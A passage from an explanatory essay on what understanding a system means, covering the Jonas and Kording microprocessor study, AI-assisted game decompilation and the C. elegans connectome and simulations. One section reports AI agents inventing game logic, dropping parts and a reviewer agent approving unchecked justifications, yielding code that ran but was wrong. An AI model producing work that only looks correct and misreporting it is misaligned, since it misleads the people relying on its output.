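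With this account, someone can predict the effect of a particular fault. If the third adder's carry output were stuck at 0, then 7 plus 1 would give 0, while 3 plus 1 would still give 4. The account also lets engineers replace parts, since anything that adds bytes correctly can replace the adder, and many electrical engineering students know several ways to build one. The 6502 therefore passes all six tests. It passes the intelligibility test because each layer needs only a short description of the layer below it, so nobody has to think about all 3,510 transistors at once.

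### Neuroscience on a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce this account of the chip. They were inspired by Lazebnik's radio but wanted to run real experiments on a more complicated device. They treated the simulated Atari as the animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. Their simulator ran about a thousand times slower than the real chip, so they simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody at the joystick. They could record every transistor without error and damage any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a brain.

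They started with the wiring. An algorithm they had developed for maps of neurons grouped the transistors around three of the registers by what each one connected to and how far away those connections were. One group contained the transistors that store data. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and the wires they share. These are real roles, and this seems to me the most successful of the analyses.

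However, the algorithm only sorted the transistors into groups. Jonas and Kording could tell what each group did because they already knew how the chip worked. A neuroscientist might also have mistaken the groups for different cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups differ only in their wiring.

Jonas and Kording next lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

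| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, but this doesn't affect the argument.) No transistor in a 6502 is specialised for Donkey Kong, since the designers finished the chip years before the game existed. But a neuroscientist who found that damage to one spot abolished one behaviour might well conclude that the spot was specialised for it, and by the same reasoning, some of the 186 would be Donkey Kong transistors. The damage probably affects the three games differently because they use different instructions while starting up. With the stuck carry in the adder, for example, a game that needs to add 7 and 1 before its first frame may crash, while a game that only adds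 3 and 1 will be unaffected.

Jonas and Kording then recorded from single transistors. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like a neuron's impulse, and compared each transistor's spiking rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors spiked much more often at particular brightness levels. In a brain, such a pattern would be classic evidence that a cell helps to represent brightness. Yet none of the five examples they showed had anything directly to do with the pixel's brightness. They think these transistors were probably just more active in some stages of the game than in others, and the picture also differed between stages.

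Correlations between transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, almost every pair was so weakly correlated that the transistors looked independent, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often larger sets switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons, and some hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produced it with only simple switches.

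When averaged over larger areas, the chip's activity looked even more like a brain's. Neuroscientists often record local field potentials, which combine the activity of many neighbouring cells, and Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching in several regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, roughly following a power law. Many neuroscientists take this pattern as a sign that the brain organises itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. Nobody would draw this conclusion about the 6502, because its rhythms are by-products of the program it is running. Engineers don't mention them when they explain how the chip works.

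Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, a statistical method, to try to work out from the same averages which regions influence which. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the past of both signals predicts the second better than the second's past alone. They correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator. But they also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher without the engineers' account could not have told which results were correct.

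Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to look for a few underlying signals that could be mixed in different proportions to reproduce the activity of all 3,510 transistors. They chose six signals because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals they knew existed in the chip. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but neither explains how the chip adds two numbers or decodes an instruction.

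The methods kept finding real regularities, so the results are hard to dismiss as noise, but none of the methods revealed the processor's layers or led to the idea of a gate, an adder or an instruction. The study is weaker because Jonas and Kording never said in advance what result would have counted as success, so their verdict that the methods "stayed well short" of understanding is a judgement rather than a measurement. The Granger arrows come closest to something one could score.

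Jonas and Kording's simulator also complicates the case against wiring diagrams. They pointed out that they could not have done the study without the chip's complete wiring. Together with a description of how a single transistor behaves, the wiring was enough to predict everything the digital circuit would do. But although they could predict the chip's behavior almost perfectly from the start, they still needed an explanation of it.

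### Objections and replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT before publication, some in the audience told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. One critic told him he had only shown that he was a bad experimentalist. In a Q&A with the public, Jonas also said that many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves (Jonas and Kording, 2017, *PLOS Science Wednesday*).

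The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the 6502, whereas brains evolved. Brains vary in their responses, rewire themselves as they learn, and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Above all, a chip's software is separate from its hardware, but Sejnowski argued that in the brain "the software is the hardware". He saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both.

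Jonas and Kording had conceded most of these differences in the paper, but argued that many of them should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. The chip has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also always does the same thing in the same situation and can't compensate for damage. They argued that if a method fails on the chip, its users need a reason to trust it on the brain.

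I find this reply convincing for Granger causality and for the averages, since nothing about evolution obviously makes those methods more reliable. I find it less convincing for the lesions. A 6502 can run any program, so no transistor could have been specific to one game, and calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" was bound to be absurd. If Sejnowski is right that a brain's circuits are also its programs, some of those circuits may be dedicated to particular behaviours. Jonas and Kording themselves accept that removing a single neuron from a worm or a fly can markedly change its behaviour.

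Other critics objected that the behaviours were a very coarse measure, since a game either draws its first frame or doesn't. A questioner pointed out to Jonas that researchers who study monkeys can test many specific actions, and may find that a lesion impairs reaching but not grasping. Jonas answered that the chip could in principle compute anything, but agreed that he and Kording had used a narrow set of behaviours. The paper suggests it would be better to have the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition, and see which lesions disrupt it. Jonas and Kording doubt that anyone could do the same with a brain, because even a simple task combines attention, perception and movement.

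Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes experiments that he thinks would have worked. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until it was clear that the transistor was a switch. Stimulating small groups of transistors would then reveal the gates, and stimulating larger circuits would reveal the adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these results might give something like the engineers' account of the chip. Benster accepts that this plan depends on the chip having modules, and that nobody knows whether a brain can be divided in the same way. He also notes that lesions in brains tend to change behaviour subtly instead of stopping it. In one study of young zebrafish, destroying cells in an area that seemed important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

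The people who studied the Visual6502 netlist worked out what the circuit was doing with far less data than Jonas and Kording had, which is some evidence for Benster's side. But unlike the imaginary neuroscientist, they already knew what registers, adders and instructions were, and roughly what they were looking for. Jonas and Kording would probably agree that this knowledge matters, since they wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. Kording's slides for a talk with Jonas, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, propose improvements to most of the methods, such as running many more programs and relating instructions to activity, but the only entry for local averages and Granger causality is "No idea!"

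Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one failed attempt does not mean a whole field will fail when it has spent decades developing its own tools and theories. He compared neuroscience to astronomy, where people catalogued the motions of the planets long before Newton explained them. He disagrees with Jonas and Kording less than it seems, because they concluded that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking", and they too wanted better theories.

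### Rebuilding a program from its binary

The same problem exists in software. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names and comments that explain what each part is for. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a chip like the 6502 runs, and usually discards the names and comments. Game companies normally ship the binary and keep the source code. Decompiling a game means writing new source code for it from the binary alone.

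Hobbyists have done this for years with old video games. Some want to run a game on new machines or modify it, and speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible, look for glitches to exploit. Many hobbyists hold themselves to a strict standard called matching decompilation, which requires them to write source code that the original compiler, with the original settings, turns into exactly the same bytes as the released game.

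Decomp Academy's *Learn GameCube Decompilation* teaches the method one function at a time. A function is a short section of a program that does one job. The student reads the original machine instructions and writes some C that might have produced them. A compiler from 2001 translates the C into machine instructions, and the site compares them with the originals. A function that does the same thing as the original still fails if its instructions differ. For example, adding three numbers in a different order may give the same total, but the compiler may produce different instructions.

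Until recently, a small team of volunteers could spend years decompiling one game. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, February 2026) describes using AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through a task by themselves, on the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2. The share of matched code quickly rose from about 25% to 58%, but progress then slowed and stalled at around 75%, "perhaps for good".

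It did not stall for long. In August, Lewis (2026) announced in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* that the first Snowboard Kids was completely matched, after 84 days of work compared with 596 for the sequel. Lewis warned against giving AI all the credit, since he had nearly two years of practice by then and human experts had intervened in about 4.8% of the changes that produced a match. He also said that working out what a function did was generally not the hard part, which suggests that much of the effort went into finding the exact wording of the source code that would make the compiler produce the right bytes.

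By October, several much better-known games, including GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo, had passed major milestones. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that AI was largely finishing projects on which volunteers had spent five or six years. The tools had also improved, but the main reason it gives for the progress is that a match is an unambiguous pass or fail, so an agent can try, check and try again for hours without anyone grading its work. The models were also improving quickly. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the binary challenges in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

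One project shows what can happen without such a check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how Heumann and some friends used AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. In the first month, three agents wrote code while a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The game started up, displayed its menu and loaded its maps. The code was also very easy to read.

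It was still wrong. The agents had made up some of the game's logic and left out other parts that they treated as unnecessary. They had replaced a read of a setting from memory with an elaborate lookup system that was vastly slower. The reviewing agent let much of this through because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying their changes and didn't check them against the original game. Heumann concluded that he had never defined "correct", so he added an automatic check that compared each function with the original and reported a pass or a fail. Tom's Hardware reported that 83% of the functions matched byte for byte.

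Heumann's first month shows the risk of relying on a working copy as evidence of understanding. The Visual6502 team could take a running game as a good sign because they had traced the circuit from photographs, without trying to produce any particular behaviour. Heumann's agents were trying to produce a game that ran, and there are many ways to get a menu onto a screen. Relying on readable code is also risky, because anyone who reasoned from the agents' code would have reached false conclusions about the game.

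### What an exact match shows

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that had tracked the progress of matching projects since 2024, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports the reasons given by the site's administrator, who uses the name Encounter. Encounter wrote that AI speeds up decompilation significantly with guidance and human review, but objected to how people were using it. Some had been copying unfinished projects, having an AI complete them, and contributing little or nothing back. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. Encounter also said that the site's progress bars, which had once kept people motivated "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort", had turned the hobby into "a hollow numbers game".

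This reaction has a basis beyond resentment at being overtaken. When people matched functions by hand, somebody had to read each one closely, so when a project reached 60%, somebody had read about 60% of the code. An AI agent can now raise the percentage without anyone reading the code. The percentage still measures how much of the code has been matched, but it no longer indicates how much any person knows about the game.

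If the rebuilt source produces the same bytes as the original, it will behave identically in every situation, including those that no player has ever reached. No amount of playing the game could establish this. But an exact match does not show that the source explains how the game works. In principle, a programmer could paste the game's machine instructions into a C file as a long list of numbers and get a perfect match that was no easier to follow than the binary.

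A match also doesn't show that the names and comments are right, because they don't affect the compiled bytes. Suppose an agent calls a number "gravity" when it sets the distance of the camera. The function will still match, but the name will mislead later readers. To find the mistake, someone has to apply the intervention test, for example by halving the number, rebuilding the game and checking whether the characters jump higher. If the camera distance changes instead, the name is wrong.

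Matching therefore guarantees that the source is a faithful version of the game to study. According to TechSpot, AI has made old code far easier to understand wherever there is a way to test the results, and that seems right if "understanding" includes reading the source after it has been matched. Lewis hopes speedrunners will use the Snowboard Kids source to find out how the computer-controlled racers choose their paths and exactly what determines a player's speed. To answer those questions, someone will still have to read the relevant functions, or ask an AI to explain them and then test the explanation by changing the code and playing the game.

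## The worm C. elegans: what its wiring diagram explained

Caenorhabditis elegans is a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986, biologists in Cambridge published a map of its nervous system, showing all 302 neurons and most of the connections between them. Biologists now call such a map a connectome, and this was the first for any animal. The map resembles the 6502's list of transistors, but nobody designed the worm, so there is no engineers' account to check an explanation against. Neuroscientists have argued ever since about how much the map explained.

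### Why Brenner chose a worm

Sydney Brenner had helped discover how genes carry the instructions for proteins. By 1963 he thought other people would soon solve the remaining problems, and he wanted to move on to how animals develop and how their nervous systems work. That June he complained to Max Perutz, the head of his laboratory, that nobody in either field knew how to break a process down into unit steps (Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces the letter). Molecular biologists had done this for heredity by studying bacteria and their viruses, which are simple and breed in enormous numbers, so Brenner wanted an animal he could study in much the same way. In October he proposed a small worm, though at first he had a close relative of C. elegans in mind.

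In his Nobel lecture, *Nature's Gift to Science* (2002), Brenner explained that he saw no simple path from a gene to a behaviour. He therefore split the problem into how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system produces behaviour. Both questions required knowing the nervous system's structure. Only an electron microscope could show the points where neurons meet, and because it shows such a small area at a time, he needed a tiny animal with few neurons. The fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex, according to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015). Brenner's colleague Nichol Thomson, who sliced and photographed the specimens, got a poor result from the first C. elegans he tried, which turned out to be a dauer larva, a survival form with an impenetrable skin. Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult worm gave a clear picture.

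Brenner insisted that the map be complete. With a partial map, a sceptic can always say that some undiscovered connection is responsible for a behaviour. Brenner's answer, quoted by Emmons, was "There are no other wires, we know all the wires!" Brenner wanted the description as a starting point, though his insistence on completeness sounds like the description test. Emmons writes that it was clear early on that the structure would not be enough.

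### Mapping the neurons by hand

To make the map in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick and worked from some 8,000 photographic prints. On each print they labelled the cut ends of the nerve fibres in pen, then found the same fibres on the next print and copied the labels across, until every fibre led back to a cell body. Then they followed each neuron through the stack again and listed its synapses. Each connection should have appeared twice, once for each neuron it joined, so they rechecked any that appeared only once.

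Brenner had hoped that a computer would trace the neurons. John White joined the laboratory in 1969 and built a system to do this, but the computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and never did the job well enough. White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, eventually traced the neurons by hand, and the project took 15 years.

The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between neurons. Another 2,000 junctions connect neurons to muscles. White and colleagues sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes by their shapes and connections. The layout varied so little between worms that the team could combine pictures of several animals, including a male for one stretch of the body.

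Emmons reports that when biologists later made the neurons glow in living worms, they found just one tracing error. But in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) called the published wiring diagrams "neither accurate nor complete". Both can be true because White and Southgate followed the fibres correctly but had too few pictures of some regions, including part of the nerve cord along the belly. Varshney and colleagues filled much of that gap, but thought that many gap junctions were still missing, because they are hard to see in electron micrographs.

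White and colleagues had modest aims for the map. Brenner had collected hundreds of mutants, many of which moved strangely, and the team hoped that knowing the normal wiring would help them find what was wrong with the mutants' wiring, and eventually how genes control it. This worked well for a mutant called unc-4, which swims forward normally but curls up instead of reversing when someone touches its head. White found that its belly-side motor neurons for backward movement received connections from the neurons that command forward movement, so a command to reverse no longer reached them.

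### The touch circuit

The map's best-known success is helping to explain how the worm responds to touch. Stroking a worm's head with an eyebrow hair makes it back away, and stroking its tail makes it move forward. Martin Chalfie, then a postdoctoral researcher in Brenner's laboratory, worked out the circuit with John Sulston and others. They started with neurons that run just under the skin and contain unusually large microtubules, part of a cell's internal scaffolding. When they killed these neurons with a laser, the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke.

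The team also had a good idea of what the motor neurons at the end of the circuit did. The neurons' shapes suggested that one set drives the worm forward and another, pointing the opposite way, drives it backward. Killing each set with the laser supported this, as did experiments on Ascaris, a parasite of pigs. Ascaris is a hundred times longer than C. elegans, and its matching motor neurons are big enough for physiologists to record from.

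Chalfie then used the wiring diagram to find which interneurons, the cells between sensory and motor neurons, linked the two. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, he predicted from the diagram and earlier research that one set of interneurons controls forward movement and another backward movement, then killed them with the laser to confirm it. The core of the circuit fits in a table, using the three-letter names that White and colleagues gave the neuron classes.

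| Place touched | Touch neurons | Essential interneuron | Motor neurons | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | ALM, AVM | AVD | VA, DA | Backs away |
| Tail | PLM | PVC | VB, DB | Moves forward |

This explanation passes the intervention test, because Chalfie predicted what would happen when he destroyed particular cells. It also passes the intelligibility test, because anyone who has read the table can work out that a worm without PVC will ignore a touch on the tail but still back away from a touch on the head.

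However, the diagram gave Chalfie only a short list of candidate neurons. It did not show which connections mattered, so he needed the laser to choose between the candidates. The PLM neurons make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one class, PVC, is essential for the response. PLM connects to it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, two of the touch neurons' 58 synapses form the crucial link to AVD. A researcher who assumed that the most heavily connected neurons were the most important would probably have picked the wrong ones. Early guesses about how signals flow through the worm were mostly wrong.

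Other researchers used the same approach to study feeding, egg-laying and the response to smells, and by 2013 they had found a role in at least one behaviour for more than 60% of the neuron classes. They had much less success working out whole circuits from the wiring diagram. Most of the worm's behaviour depends on the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres in the head. Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent there, because the neurons are so heavily interconnected that a signal could get from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. The diagram therefore rules out very few of the routes a signal might take.

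### What the map leaves out

A micrograph of a synapse does not show whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, so researchers still mostly infer this. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) followed the usual convention that 26 neurons inhibit their targets and the rest excite them, then checked that its main results held when excitation and inhibition were predicted from gene activity instead. The wiring diagram also gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, which is a poor guide to how strongly one affects the other, as the touch circuit shows. It contains no information about timing. Oliver Hobert, who has long studied the worm, told Scientific American that a connectome is like a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where or when they are driving.

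The wiring diagram also leaves out neuromodulators. These chemicals, which include dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides, change how neurons behave for seconds to hours. They can drift well beyond the synapse, so an electron microscope cannot show which cells they will reach.

Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm, and Eve Marder, who studies the nerves of the crab's stomach, have argued that for these reasons wiring alone does not determine what a circuit will do. In the crab, a cluster of fewer than 30 neurons produces two rhythms, one for grinding food and one for squeezing it onwards. Physiologists have known the cluster's wiring for decades. Yet some of its neurons switch from one rhythm to the other depending on which neuromodulators are present, while the wiring stays the same.

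Researchers used a computer to create artificial synapses between two of the crab's neurons that had none between them. The computer measured both neurons' voltages and injected into each neuron the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have produced. The neurons began to fire in turn. The researchers then kept this wiring the same and changed either the strength of the artificial synapses or the size of one of the currents through the cell membrane. Either change greatly altered how long each cycle took, so even for two neurons, a wiring diagram does not determine the rhythm.

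Inferring the mechanism from the rhythm is no easier. In a simulation of five neurons, the middle neuron could follow either a fast rhythm or a slow one. Weakening any of three sets of connections made it switch, so someone who saw only the switch could not have told which set had been weakened.

Bargmann and Marder also give the example of ADL, a sensory neuron in the worm that detects a pheromone (a chemical worms use to signal to each other). ADL's chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote attraction to it. The wiring diagram includes both sets of connections, but what the worm does depends on its state at the time.

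This argument shows that the map could be compatible with many patterns of activity, but not how inaccurate predictions based on it would be. The 6502 simulator worked with a very crude rule for how transistors behave, and perhaps crude guesses about neurons would have been good enough too. To find out, someone had to stimulate the worm's neurons and compare the responses with the predictions.

### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

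Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for almost the whole head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons contained one protein that activates the cell under purple light and another that glows more brightly as calcium rises, which happens when a neuron is active. Coloured labels let them identify each neuron. They kept the worms still but awake, aimed a light pulse of up to half a second at one neuron, and watched the others for 30 seconds before stimulating the next.

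The researchers tested 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They judged 1,310 pairs, or 6%, to be functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, whether directly or through other neurons. They set a strict threshold so that only about 5% of the accepted connections should be false positives. Many of the remaining pairs were uncertain because a neuron might respond in one trial and not in the next. At least 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, and the true share is probably higher because the researchers could detect inhibition only in neurons that were already active.

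To test how well the wiring diagram predicted these responses, they then built a computer model of the network with connection strengths based on the connectome, signs predicted from gene activity, and standard assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. Signals in the model could travel along every path, including indirect ones. They stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the results with the responses in real worms.

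The usual measure of fit, R-squared, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers allowed the model one adjustable factor to convert its voltages into changes in brightness, but R-squared was still below zero. Guessing the average every time, with no knowledge of the wiring, would have produced smaller errors overall.

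Still, neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, and pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger ones. The wiring diagram was somewhat useful for predicting which neurons affect each other, but very poor for predicting by how much.

The model could also have failed because of its assumptions rather than the map. One plausible cause is the assumed signs of the connections, meaning whether each one excites or inhibits. For example, a temperature-sensing neuron called AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but excites it by releasing neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding new connections. The fit improved but remained poor. A large fraction of the neuron pairs with direct synapses also showed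 no functional connection, a discrepancy that does not depend on any model.

The worms themselves are another reason for caution. The added genes made them sluggish. After a drug switched on the light-sensitive protein, they moved at an average of 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The researchers acknowledge that signals may travel differently in such animals. Some connections might also work only in states, such as hunger, that a worm held still under a microscope never enters.

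### Signals that bypass the wiring

White and colleagues had warned in 1986 that some neuropeptides act at a distance and would not show up in their pictures. To test how much this matters, Randi and colleagues studied 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. These small packets hold neuropeptides and chemicals such as dopamine. Ordinary synapses mostly keep working without UNC-31. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than other worms, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, though still poorly. This would be expected if the signals missing from the diagram are partly carried by chemicals released from these vesicles.

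A neuron called RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three classes of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. A search for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. Some of these signals arrived within a second, much faster than biologists usually expect of neuromodulators.

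Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, tried to map all such routes. They started from laboratory tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and kept the 92 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor genes for which the receptor responded to low concentrations of the neuropeptide. They then used gene activity data to work out which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have its receptor. They counted two neurons as connected if the first makes a neuropeptide that the second can detect and their fibres run close enough together.

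A map of neuropeptide connections depends on how far neuropeptides can travel, which was difficult to determine. They probably travel beyond the neurons that touch their source. Of the 23 receptors checked, 21 were on at least one neuron that never touches a source of the receptor's neuropeptide. The receptor would be useless there if neuropeptides could reach only neurons in direct contact. Even a map that allowed connections only within the same bundle of fibres contained 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Allowing neuropeptides to spread through a whole region of the body, such as the head, raised this to 44%.

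These are potential connections inferred from genes, and nobody has observed most of them carrying a signal. A map that includes a third of all possible connections also helps even less in narrowing down how the worm works than the tangled wiring of the nerve ring does.

*Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compares groups of closely linked neurons in the wiring with groups in the measured signals, and finds that their boundaries do not match. The best-connected neurons, or hubs, also differ, except for one pair called AVE. But the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat, form a separate group in both. This is surprising because in the neuropeptide map, every class of pharyngeal neuron gets at least 90% of its inputs from the rest of the body. Perhaps many of those routes are rarely used, or too slow to show up in 30 seconds.

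### Recordings from moving worms

Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread through stationary worms. In work published in 2026, Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues at MIT instead studied how worms navigate by smell. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* reports that they recorded more than 100 neurons while worms crawled towards smells they liked or away from smells they disliked. Worms change direction by reversing and then turning. The team found that ten neurons became active in a regular order during each turn, and that the activity of one of them, SAA, predicted which way the worm would go.

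The team also found that the sequence depends on tyramine, a neuromodulator released by a neuron called RIM. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the sequence and the worms' navigation. This intervention tested a mechanistic explanation of a behaviour more complicated than the touch response. A crucial part of that explanation is a chemical signal that the 1986 map could not have shown.

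Sar and colleagues took the opposite approach and simulated activity from the connectome. In their model, the neurons for forward and backward movement fell largely into separate groups whose members responded together, while the neurons that detect chemicals were scattered across many groups. This fits the history of work on the connectome, in which researchers found the movement circuits early and had trouble with the rest. But this result comes from a model, and Randi and colleagues' results are a reason to be wary of models built from the wiring. Sar and colleagues also describe the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

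### Indispensable, or no explanation at all

In 2012, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon debated the value of connectomes with Sebastian Seung, a prominent advocate of mapping larger brains. Movshon said the worm's "connectome by itself has not explained anything". He granted that people had based elegant experiments on it, but pointed out that nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. He was applying something like the prediction test to the whole animal, and people who simulate entire worms have since tried to meet that standard.

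Chalfie called the connectome "absolutely critical". He was referring to the touch circuit, where he could predict the effects of killing particular neurons, so he was applying the intervention test to a single reflex. Bargmann defended the connectome as a source of hypotheses, telling Scientific American that her laboratory consults it before every experiment. That is a good reason to have made the map, but supplying hypotheses is not one of the tests of understanding.

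The disagreement is partly between disciplines. Brenner's group were geneticists, who wanted to know how an animal builds its nervous system. Most neuroscientists of the time, whom Brenner called "the electricians", studied electrical activity and learning, which the wiring diagram does not show. White felt that his talk presenting the diagram "went down like a lead balloon" at a symposium in 1983.

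Movshon seems right about the connectome "by itself". Even the touch circuit depended on laser experiments and on recordings from a different worm, and Randi and colleagues later showed how poor predictions are when they rely mostly on the wiring. But he also said that the map had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm, which is hard to reconcile with the touch circuit or the unc-4 mutant. The map even helped researchers find its limits. Randi and colleagues could argue that RID's signals travel outside the synapses only because they knew nearly all of the synapses. Brenner had this use in mind when he insisted on finding every wire.

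The atlas of measured responses does better than the connectome on one version of the prediction test, in which Randi and colleagues used each to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. It is less clear that the atlas explains more, because a person could not reason from it any more than from the connectome. It is a very large table of what happens to one neuron when another is active.

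Despite her enthusiasm, Bargmann did not want a "Manhattan Project" to map larger brains. She said that geneticists knew how to sequence DNA before they took on the human genome, but neuroscientists were "not quite good enough at reading" connectomes.

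## Simulated worms and flies: whether realistic behaviour is enough

When Movshon complained in 2012 that nobody had a comprehensive model of the worm's nervous system, people had been trying to build one since 1991, when the first model of crawling appeared, according to the magazine Asterisk. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. They did not know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. A worm built this way will react correctly to a poke whether or not its neurons resemble real ones. Later simulations of worms and flies move much more convincingly, but for many of them it is still doubtful whether the neurons resemble real ones.

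### A standard for a simulated worm

Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, want to measure the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell in the worm. The group includes Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, and several leading worm biologists. A cell's input-output function describes how its activity depends on the cells that influence it, and covers neuropeptides and spontaneous activity as well as synapses. They would combine these functions into one model and connect it to a simulated body in a simulated world. The model succeeds if it matches the animal's behaviour "under a range of conditions, stimuli, and perturbations".

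A perturbation is a deliberate change, such as silencing a neuron, so this criterion combines the construction, prediction and intervention tests. A single model also has to reproduce crawling, feeding, egg-laying, defecation and mating, and hundreds of simulated worms should differ from each other about as much as real ones do. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning because it takes too long to record at the scale they need.

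They estimate that the measurements would take about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. The paper converts this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours. An automated microscope could record about 50,000 worms a year, so the work would take about two years, which is demanding but not unreasonable.

Haspel and colleagues call prediction "only the first step" because its purpose is to show whether the model is right. Once a model's predictions have proved accurate, researchers can use it for experiments that would be slow or impossible in a worm, such as removing one kind of ion channel from one neuron. They can then use the results to work out what the circuits do, in terms such as memory or decision-making. Simulating a worm perfectly would not be enough to pass the intelligibility test, just as simulating the 6502 was not.

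### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to simulate the whole animal, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's entire brain. By early 2011, he and Stephen Larson had a team. According to Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, the project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The team built one program that simulates the neurons, with equations in the style of Hodgkin and Huxley, and another that simulates the body moving through fluid or gel. Signals ran from the neurons to the body but not back, a serious limitation that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

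The simulated neurons are mostly guesswork. According to OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document, the default model gives every chemical synapse the same strength and all 302 neurons the same four ion channels, which the team borrowed from a model of the worm's muscle. In 2018, part of this model produced waves of muscle activity travelling from head to tail, as in a worm crawling forward. But the modellers had supplied the rhythm by injecting regular pulses of current into two motor neurons and the head muscles. They had also linked neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. The waves show that such a circuit can pass a rhythm along the body, but not how the worm generates one.

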